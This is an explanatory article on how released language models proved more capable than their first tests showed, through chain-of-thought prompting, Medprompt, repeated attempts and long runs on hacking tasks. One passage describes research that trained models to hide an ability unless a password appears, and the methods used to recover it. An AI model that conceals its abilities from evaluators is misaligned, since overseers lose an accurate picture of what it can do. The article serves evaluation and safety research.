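# How released AI models turned out to be more capable than their first tests showed

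## What counts as a capability jump after release

A capability jump after release is a rise in an AI model's measured ability that occurs after its developer has published the model and its first test results, and that does not require building a new model. The gain may come from better-worded requests, more attempts at each task, software that lets the model use tools, or a modest amount of further training. Most of the documented cases concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In an early case, a model scored higher on arithmetic problems when users asked it to write out its reasoning before answering.

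Whether a given case deserves the name depends on what one takes "the model" to be, and on how hard the first testers tried.

### Models, tests and elicitation

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. During training, a program has the model predict the next token (a short word or part of one) across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each error. Later rounds of training adjust them further so that the model follows instructions. After that, the weights stay fixed. As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the model in use calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and a separate rule picks one. The product people see also includes standing instructions, filters, stored notes about the user, and connections to search engines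 and other programs. These additions can change results a good deal without changing the weights. Lin cites a benchmark of factual questions on which the accuracy of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, rose by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent when a program first fetched relevant text for it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Before release, developers run benchmarks of general skill, tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Many publish the results in a document called a system card. Ability and refusal need separate tests because a model's refusals don't show how skilled it is. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5's skill at running a harmful influence campaign in July 2026, the fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic measured the skill on a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual refusals, and reported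 that this version remained well below the level an autonomous operation would need.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists common methods: prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It also lists the agent scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. This is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can act, read the result and act again. The Institute cites research estimating that such methods improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would, a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Fine-tuning is a heavier intervention that trains the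 model further, usually on far less data than the original training used, and so changes its weights.

In guidelines from March 2024, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that a first test should at least give the model room to reason before it acts, a command line whose output it can read, and some way of handling tasks too long for the text it can take in at once. When a test falls short of the model's best, the difference between the reported score and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation is called the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows how small losses could produce a large gap: if nine choices in the set-up each preserve 90 per cent of a model's performance, and the losses multiply, the test captures 39 per cent of it. At 95 per cent each, the test captures 63 per cent. The paper adds that real settings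 interact and can compensate for one another, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

### Four conditions for a clean case

A clear case of a jump meets four conditions. The model's weights are the same in both tests, or the people reporting the gain know how the weights changed. Both tests use the same tasks. The earlier score comes with a date and a description of the set-up. The later score is higher by more than chance would explain.

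A gain that seems to come from a scaffold can come mostly from new weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron in March, and a laboratory tests it on 200 chemistry questions. Heron gets 80 right, or 40 per cent. In June the developer replaces the model's weights but keeps the name. In September another group builds a scaffold with a search tool and tests Heron on the same questions. It gets 140 right, or 70 per cent, which is 30 points higher than in March. The group then repeats the March set-up, without the scaffold, on the September weights, and Heron gets 124 right, or 62 per cent. So 22 of the 30 points came from the new weights. The scaffold added the other eight, but that result applies only to the new weights. If the developer has withdrawn the March weights, nobody can measure how much the scaffold would have improved their score.

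Models with different names can also share the same weights. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model. Fable has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which is offered to a few trusted partners, does not. A user who compared the two on a hacking task would be measuring the effect of the safeguards. Outsiders often cannot tell what has changed in a commercial service. *The Refutability Gap* (2026), a critique of claims about machine reasoning, lists continuous model updates among the reasons researchers cannot reproduce published results. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep a copy.

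The condition on weights depends on a philosophical choice about what counts as the same model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a model by its weights and architecture. They treat prompts, sampling rules and scaffolds as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases for forgeries. They admit that this is largely a convention, and that a sufficiently complex scaffold might reasonably count as part of a new model. On that reading, some gains from agent software belong to a different system and don't count as capability jumps. The convention based on weights seems more useful for judging a release, because the developer releases the weights and other people keep inventing scaffolds afterwards.

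Reports of the earlier score often leave out details of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor searched academic papers that test language models and found that only 18.4 per cent of those available in full text stated when the test took place. Many recent models can be run with or without a long reasoning phase before they answer, and 21.2 per cent of full-text articles on such models said which setting the researchers had used. Without these details, a later team cannot be sure what conditions produced the score it is trying to beat.

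In the later test, a model may give right answers without having the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores every question and outputs random tokens. Given enough attempts, it will produce any answer, though it has no real abilities. Memorisation is the more practical worry. They note that GPT-4 had largely memorised a data set that researchers used to test causal reasoning. This is a case of contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in the training data. To detect such false successes, they propose changing the part of a question that matters to see whether the answer changes, then changing only the wording to see whether the answer stays the same. If the model's weights are fixed, training cannot introduce new contamination between the earlier and later tests, but a search tool can still find the answers online.

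### Three kinds of jump

Cases that meet all four conditions can still differ in what produced the gain.

Sometimes the ability was present and the test missed it. METR's guidelines call such failures "spurious". Examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a model that declines on ethical grounds, and a model that submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. A small fix removes each of these and works on nearly every task. However, removing an obstacle may not reveal any hidden ability. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested whether language models could audit small neural networks containing known, planted relationships. When the models had only one reply and could not ask questions, they argued that the task was impossible. An explicit instruction ended the refusals, but without tools the models recovered no more of the planted relationships than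 before. The study recommends counting refusals separately from wrong answers and testing any new elicitation method on cases where there is nothing to find.

In other cases, the ability appears when someone gives the model more reasoning tokens, attempts or tools, or runs more copies of it. The first test may have been fair for the resources it used, and the useful question is who can afford the additional resources. Such gains matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it produces its answer.

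The remaining possibility is that further training added the ability. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable layer. Harding and Sharadin accordingly treat the result as a second model. But they allow that fine-tuning is indirect evidence about the original if it brings out a skill with a tiny fraction of the initial training computation, because most of that skill was probably there already.

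That concession blurs the line between adding an ability and uncovering one, and experiments give reason to take it seriously. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked when the ability was hidden by the more stubborn of the two methods used. The researchers knew the ability was in the weights throughout because they had hidden it themselves. Outside a laboratory nobody knows this, so the best available clue to whether training added an ability or uncovered it is how much training the gain required.

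Scaffolds also fall on both sides of the division. One that reminds the model how much of its budget is left fixes a fault in the test, while one that runs a hundred copies in parallel mostly spends more money. METR has a middle category, "tradeoffs", for failures that are easy to fix on any one task but where the fix makes results worse elsewhere. For example, checking every step carefully catches mistakes, but on a long task it can use up the budget before the model finishes.

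### Why a failed test is only a lower bound

All three kinds of jump are possible because a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Gwern Branwen (2020), an independent writer, made this point in *GPT 3* with a heading that testers still repeat, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Branwen had spent June 2020 experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3 and had seen people report failures that a better prompt fixed. Branwen argued that testers should ask whether any prompt works, and compared the problem to an IQ test, which people can easily fail on purpose or because they dislike the examiner, but are unlikely to ace by accident.

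A test usually uses one set-up, and a model might score higher under another. Leaving aside luck and memorised answers, the reported score is therefore a lower bound on the highest score the model can reach under any set-up, however low the reported score is. Finding that highest score would mean trying every set-up, and the possible prompts alone are too many for that.

Branwen's evidence is uneven. On a benchmark called Word in Context, GPT-3 did worse than chance in OpenAI's paper, and better prompting alone raised its score above 70 per cent. A second example is weaker. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used the text-adventure game AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would fail. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. But the game ran on a version of GPT-3 with different weights, because it had been trained further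 on adventure stories. And because Marcus and Davis had selected for failure, the same version would probably have got some of the questions right on a second try.

Taken alone, the argument also makes it impossible for any test to support a claim that a model cannot do something, because anyone can reply that the right prompt has not been found yet. Branwen's essay does not go that far. It names four usual causes of failure: too little room for context, a bad prompt, a text encoding that hides individual letters and digits from the model, and random sampling. Branwen rules these out before considering the explanation that language models will never solve the problem. GPT-3 came close to that kind of failure on parity, a test with the answers 0 and 1. It gave the two answers almost exactly equal probability however many worked examples the prompt contained. This is stronger evidence of inability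 than a wrong answer, since a model that was beginning to learn the task should have favored one answer, but it is still evidence about only one method of teaching the task.

A claim about the limits of a model's capabilities is much easier to test if it names a budget. Testers have no practical way to test the claim that no set-up will ever take a model past level L, but a single successful team can disprove the prediction that no team spending a million dollars will do so. Believing such a prediction in advance requires a record of how much that kind of effort has added to other models. A reply in the online exchange *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* (2024) proposes using this record to build a probability distribution for what a well-funded actor could get out of the model over several years, and treating the model as dangerous if the 95 per cent upper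 bound crosses the dangerous level. The writer expected future research to supply the regularities this needs, and also proposed correcting the estimates by how wrong past predictions had been.

METR's procedure is a more modest version of the same idea. Testers fix the spurious failures, make an honest attempt to fix the rest on a practice set of tasks, and then state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR had not yet run a full evaluation using these recommendations and described them as reasoned guesses. *The Elicitation Game* shows why the testers' statement needs an outside check, because a team that had relied on prompts for the coding task could have made it in good faith and been wrong. The experiment used deliberately hidden abilities, which may be harder to recover than ones a tester has overlooked,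 so it does not show how common such mistakes are.

A test score below the danger level is weak grounds for releasing a model until someone estimates how much more capable users could make it. A safety margin allows for that difference. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Companies acknowledge this problem in their policies more readily than they measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave one provider 50 per cent on this point. The provider's policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but offered no evidence that its testers would try as hard as the people likely to misuse it.

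## Step-by-step prompting of early large models

In 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, researchers found that it solved several times as many school arithmetic problems when the prompt led it to write out its working, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The weights were the same, and the addition to the prompt could be as short as five words. This is the earliest well-documented jump, although the technique was already in use. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) credits Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell with a similar phrase in 2021, which they had tried on a simple arithmetic problem without measuring its effect across tasks.

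### One problem answered two ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method by asking a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In the usual set-up of the time, the prompt began with a few solved problems that gave only the answers. The model followed that pattern and answered at once, and in this example it gave 27. When the solved problems also included the working, the model wrote that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 and that 3 plus 6 makes 9, which is the correct answer.

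A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to answer 23 − 20 + 6 at once, it must do both the subtraction and the addition in the single pass that produces the answer. If it writes out the steps, one pass produces the 3, which becomes part of the text the model reads in every later pass. The last step is then to add 3 and 6, which are both already in the text. Harder problems also get more passes, because they take more steps to write down.

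The gain could come from the extra passes through the model or from the written steps it can read back, and Wei and colleagues tried to separate the two. They had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, write a row of dots before its answer, as long as the equation the problem needed. This gave it extra passes but nothing useful to read back. It solved 6.4 per cent of a set of word problems, against 6.5 per cent when it answered at once and 14.3 per cent when it wrote real steps. When it wrote the steps after the answer, it solved 6.1 per cent. The written steps therefore seem to matter, and they have to come before the answer. The experiment doesn't show that extra passes are useless in principle, since nobody had trained LaMDA to use the dots.

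### Eight worked examples

The word problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems that usually take several steps. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand, each with its working shown, and put them before every question. For the baseline, they used the same examples without the working. They always took the model's most probable next token, so the results did not depend on random sampling.

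Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, went from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, went from 15.6 to 46.9, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code (snapshot code-davinci-002), from 19.7 to 63.1. An earlier team had reached 55 per cent on this kind of problem by fine-tuning GPT-3 and adding a second model to check its answers. With eight examples in the prompt, PaLM scored slightly higher than that and Codex clearly higher, though neither is the model that team fine-tuned.

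Step-by-step prompting didn't help small models. Accuracy fell from 2.2 to 0.5 per cent for the smallest GPT-3 model in the study, and from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent for one with roughly 6.7 billion weights. These models wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. The effect also depended on the kind of problem. With text-davinci-002, accuracy fell from 90.9 to 88.8 per cent on problems that need a single operation, but rose from 33.8 to 91.7 per cent on a set that needs several. It fell by six percentage points on a benchmark of common-sense questions.

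Only some of these results count as improvements after release. Anyone with an OpenAI account could query the GPT-3 models and Codex. PaLM was not open to the public, which is why Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) could not test it in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. PaLM's improvement is good evidence about step-by-step prompting, but no outsider could have produced it.

Wei and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Branwen, that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and supported it with a controlled comparison. One of their side experiments suggests that the new scores were lower bounds too. Two of the researchers tried their best to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items and failed, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without that third attempt, the paper might have reported that these models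 couldn't reverse a list.

### Five words

Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They put the phrase "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let the model continue, and then sent the whole text back with a request for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K.

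These are the most quoted numbers in the literature on prompting, but they measure the gain over a bare question, and it is somewhat smaller against a stronger baseline. Eight solved examples without any working already bring the MultiArith score to about 34 per cent, so a tester who followed the normal practice of 2020 would have seen a gap of 45 points instead of 61. The phrase was also the best on MultiArith of the nine the researchers tried that encourage reasoning. Those nine scored between 45.7 and 78.7 per cent, with an average of 67, so a tester who guessed at such a wording would still, on average, have found most of the gain. Phrases unrelated to reasoning, such as a remark about a good restaurant nearby, left the score unchanged or lowered it.

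Some of the other gains came at least partly from a badly worded baseline prompt. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the plain prompt ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and scored 12.7 per cent, far worse than random guessing. Shortening the ending to "The answer is" raised the score to 54.3 per cent, and the step-by-step phrase raised it to at most 54.8. Nearly all of the apparent 42-point gain in reasoning was therefore due to the wording of the baseline prompt. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the same change to the baseline cut the gain from 79 points to 38. The gain on MultiArith shrank only slightly, with scores of 22.7 per cent for the reworded baseline and 79.3 per cent for the step-by-step prompt.

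The larger difficulty is that text-davinci-002 had different weights from the GPT-3 of 2020, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, using data up to June 2021. But Kojima and colleagues also tested the original model, which OpenAI still offered as "davinci", and an intermediate version. The table shows the accuracy of all three on MultiArith, in per cent.

| Version of GPT-3 | Question alone | Eight examples, answers only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with working |
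|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original) | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The top row is the clearest evidence for a jump because the weights and the questions are the same in all four columns. The researchers ran the tests in April and May 2022, and on 600 questions chance moves such scores by only a few points. Adding the working to the eight examples in the prompt raised the original model's score more than fivefold. However, the researchers measured the low scores themselves in 2022, so the comparison is with what an ordinary prompt would have shown in 2020, not with a figure OpenAI published then.

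The table also shows why it is hard to say how much of the progress between 2020 and 2022 came from prompting. The score rises 85 points from the original model with the weakest prompt that included examples to the newest model with the best prompt. If the prompt changes first, it accounts for 36 of those points and the new weights for 49; if the weights change first, they account for 26 and the prompt for 59. Each change adds more once the other has been made, so neither division is the correct one. But testing the original model with answer-only examples missed 36 points that were available without any new weights.

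Step-by-step prompting used more computation than before, but so little more that it seems fairer to say the earlier tests had missed an ability than that the extra computation had created a new one. Kojima and colleagues limited the GPT-3 models to 128 tokens per reply. In one of the wrong answers they print, about the price of chocolate bars, the model sets up the algebra but reaches the cap before solving it.

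### Tasks chosen because models failed at them

A third study from 2022, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, tested whether step-by-step prompting helped on tasks where models had done badly. The tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks built by many research groups, which human raters had also attempted for comparison. After excluding tasks with too few questions, no human baseline or awkward scoring, Suzgun and colleagues kept the 23 on which no reported model had beaten the average rater. This set became known as BIG-Bench Hard and contains 6,511 questions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Its tasks range from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions. The team wrote three worked examples for each task and tested PaLM and two public models, Codex and an instruction-following version of GPT-3.

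When tasks are chosen because models failed at them, some of the failures will have been bad luck, so scores can rise on a second test even if nothing has improved. A fresh baseline guards against this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran Codex on all 23 tasks, both with and without step-by-step working. Their scores closely matched those of Suzgun's team on every task but one, and the working helped on average. Codex had also gained more from it than the other two models. The large improvements came on tasks that resemble running a small program. On tasks about ordinary language, the working either helped modestly or lowered scores.

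Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning in the examples has to be valid. They rewrote every example so that the steps were nonsense but the final answer was still right. One includes the step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Codex did nearly as well with these examples as with the valid ones, and better than with no reasoning steps. The researchers had not tried to tune the nonsense. While preparing it, they found that the original examples for three of the tasks already contained mistakes, such as multiplying −61 by −3 and getting 123.

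This seems to conflict with the experiment on dots, in which the content of the steps mattered, but the two experiments concern different text. The examples in the prompt may mainly show the model that it should write out steps and what an answer should look like, while the content that matters is in the steps the model then writes itself. Kojima and colleagues found a result consistent with this explanation. Worked examples borrowed from a common-sense quiz helped a good deal on a mathematics test with the same multiple-choice format, but much less on MultiArith, where the answer is a number. However, Schaeffer and colleagues scored only final answers, so their data cannot confirm that Codex reasoned validly after reading invalid examples. The score rose either way, so the dispute has little effect on estimates of the gain, but it is a reason for more caution in attributing the gain to a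 hidden ability to reason logically.

### GPT-4 and the medical exam

By 2023 a tester could combine several such methods. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and a group at Microsoft soon reported its results on medical exam questions, using deliberately simple prompts. In November a larger team that included several of the same people reported new results. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a combination of prompting methods called Medprompt, which raised GPT-4's score on MedQA from 81.4 to 90.2 per cent without further training. MedQA's American portion has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned on medical questions, had reached 86.5 per cent.

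Medprompt starts with a set of practice questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each one, and a program discards the cases where it reaches the wrong answer. For each exam question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time because the model is slightly biased toward certain positions in the list. The most frequent answer is used as the final one.

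Nori and colleagues added these elements one at a time. Chain of thought contributed 3.4 of the total 8.8 percentage points gained, or a little under two fifths. The vote among shuffled answers contributed 2.2 points, or a quarter, as did putting solved examples in the prompt. These shares are approximate, because the elements overlap and adding them in a different order would have divided the credit differently. Unlike the other elements, voting depends on repeated attempts and costs five times as much per question.

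Tuning a prompt against a test can produce a score that applies only to that test, so the team had set aside a fifth of each of their nine medical data sets until the end. Average accuracy was 91.3 per cent on these held-out questions and 90.6 on the rest. The recipe also worked outside medicine, beating the bare question by an average of 7.3 points on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, against 7.1 for the medical sets. The team found no sign that test questions had been in the model's training data, but they acknowledge that this remains possible. It is less certain that both studies used the same weights. The paper identifies the model only as GPT-4 and takes its baselines from the earlier study, so an update between the two could account for part of the 8.8-point difference.

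In one comparison, GPT-4 was given five fixed examples and no voting was used. It scored 83.8 per cent when the examples included reasoning that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9 per cent when they included reasoning that GPT-4 had written. A laboratory may therefore get lower scores with prompts written by hired experts than with a method that costs almost nothing.

### Models that reason without the prompt

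Developers have since trained models to write a chain of thought whether or not the user asks for one. The main method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) traces the "reasoning models" of recent years to this technique. Wei and colleagues had observed that chain of thought helped only models above a certain size. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that threshold keeps falling as developers fine-tune for chain of thought, and a large model's way of reasoning can be passed on to a model with orders of magnitude fewer weights. Small models therefore failed to benefit in 2022 because of how they had been trained as well as their size.

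Old benchmarks have become too easy to be useful. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that the newest models score above 90 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers have stopped including it in their reports. Even before this, asking for steps helped with fewer kinds of task than the early successes suggested. *To CoT or not to CoT?* pools results from more than 100 papers, adds tests of 14 models on 20 data sets, and finds strong gains in mathematics and logic but much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam, asking for reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or reply contained an equals sign.

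Some evidence suggests that elaborate prompts can now lower a model's accuracy. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared the plain step-by-step instruction with a stricter prompt that told the model to act as a mathematical reasoning engine and use only the information in the problem. On 100 problems from GSM8K, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o scored 88 per cent with the bare question, 93 with the step-by-step instruction and 97 with the stricter prompt. The stricter prompt helped, for example, on a problem that allows 0.75 of a party bag per invited guest because a quarter of guests stay away. Without that prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests a second time. GPT-5 did better with the simple instruction, scoring 96.36 per cent over 1,317 problems, compared with 94.00 with the stricter prompt. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and attributes it to the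 stronger model taking the prompt's rules too literally.

The rules' advantage on GPT-4o rests on four problems, and a split of four to none would occur one time in eight if the prompts were equally good. The loss on GPT-5 is 31 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Khan ran each problem only once, and the study dates its GPT-5 snapshot to October 2024, many months before OpenAI released a model of that name. GPT-5 also got only 48 problems wrong with the simple instruction, so no prompt could have added much on this benchmark, though one might help more on harder problems.

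In May 2026, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* reported mixed results from a broader test, which gave 13 models spatial puzzles at several levels, with and without a request for reasoning. At one level the request raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent Chinese model, from 10.2 to 42.7 per cent, a gain similar in size to what Wei and colleagues had found four years earlier. At the same level a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 15.6 points. At the top level most of the open-weight models lost between 14 and 27 points, and much of this had little to do with spatial reasoning. The test required answers in a strict computer-readable format and within a fixed number of tokens. The written reasoning used up the tokens, and for one model the share of replies in a valid format fell from 70.4 to 7.3 per cent. A tester who looked only at the total score would have recorded a loss of ability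 where a larger token budget might have shown none.

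## More attempts and longer runs with the same model

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. It can be perhaps a hundred extra tokens when a model writes out the steps of an arithmetic problem, or fifty million when a modern agent works on a hacking task. Someone can run the model many times from scratch and keep the best result, or give it one long run in which it can try an approach, see it fail and use what it learned. Neither method changes the model's weights or takes much skill, so any customer willing to pay can exceed the budget that the first testers set.

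### Counting separate attempts

The usual measure for separate attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over all its tasks.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of solving each task in half of a benchmark, and no chance of solving the rest. With one attempt at each task, it scores 5 per cent on average. The chance that it fails a solvable task twenty times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. With twenty attempts at each task, it solves about 88 per cent of the solvable half on average, which raises its score to about 44 per cent. More attempts can't raise the score above 50 per cent, because the model has no chance of solving the other half.

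Nobody could have predicted that jump from the one-attempt score alone. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving each task would solve about 64 per cent of them within twenty attempts, while a model that always solved one task in twenty and never solved the others would stay at 5 per cent. To predict the gain, a tester has to know how the success rate varies between tasks. Measuring that takes many attempts at each task, because a model with a 5 per cent chance per attempt is still quite likely to fail ten times in a row.

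The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex. The tester makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With four attempts, one success and k = 2, there are six possible pairs and three of them lack the success, so the estimate is 50 per cent. Putting the observed rate of one in four into the simpler formula gives 44 per cent. That shortcut comes out too low on average, because in effect it allows the same attempt to count twice. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the standard estimate still depends on the attempts being independent and on n being reasonably large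 compared with k.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

A high pass@k means that at least one of k attempts is likely to be correct, but a user benefits only if there is some way to pick it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a model can gain from repeated attempts when answers can be checked automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, the projects' own tests checked each proposed fix. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of tasks with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43 per cent.

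The researchers also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answer 128 mathematics problems for which no such check existed. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but each problem still needed one final answer. The researchers tried having another model score the answers and taking a majority vote, which fails when the right answer turns up only once in thousands of attempts. The method that improved most over this range raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

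Hacking is much closer to the software case, because it is usually clear when an attack has worked. Repeated attempts are therefore a natural part of a security test, and Google's Naptime project allowed them when it tested whether models could find software flaws.

With enough attempts, a model will solve some problems by luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27 per cent of the mathematics problems with one attempt at each and 57 per cent with 10,000. The test checked only final answers, and a model could probably guess many of them, much like Harding and Sharadin's program that outputs random tokens. No Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, which require a program that passes tests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

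A few attempts with a cheaper model can solve more bugs for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. With the same scaffold, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite with five attempts per bug, for a total of $10.80, while GPT-4o solved 24 per cent with one attempt per bug, for $39.

### Long runs on hacking tasks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published several studies of long runs in 2026. In March, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each organization tested models on its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a cycle of acting and reading the result. They concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A run this long exceeds the amount of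 text a model can take in at once, so AISI used compaction, which typically replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size needed twice as many additional tokens as the last.

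AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and none cost as much as $60. Irregular's cost from under a dollar to $20 for most challenges, with a few approaching $100. This is cheap for someone attacking one target, but a tester needs many tasks and several runs of each. At AISI's $10 average, five runs of each task in a 71-task suite, the size AISI used in a later study, would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high for very short runs, which rarely succeed, and falls as runs get longer. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong.

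Because the tasks are private, models are less likely to have been trained on them, but outsiders can't check the results. AISI also warns that it did enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern in simulated attacks on whole networks, where each step depends on earlier ones. It covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Letting the models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

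### Beyond hacking

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. The method and error margins come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models, three successive versions each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same simple scaffold and made five runs at each task under each of two conditions. In one condition the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if it kept submitting the same one.

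The table compares the study's budgets with the largest budgets typically used in published tests of each benchmark. The gains are averages over the six models and both conditions.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
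| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains have margins almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems.

The first two rows seem to contradict AISI's own summary, which says that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent (AISI does not say whether it means percentage points). But the two figures have different starting points. Published TerminalBench tests limit time, not tokens, and the limit varies by task from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted this into a range of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from 7.3 million. A test capped at a million tokens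 would therefore leave out much of the gain, while the published tests with the most generous limits leave out little. Since the median time limit is only 15 minutes, an ordinary TerminalBench score probably falls in between.

Part of the apparent benefit of longer runs comes from more guesses, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that a model could not simply work through the options. On the remaining questions, further submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold told the model whether it was right, and 9.3 when it did not. A person who needs a model to answer such a question has no one to confirm the answer, so 9.3 is closer to what that person could gain. Even that figure assumes the person can pick out the right answer from the others.

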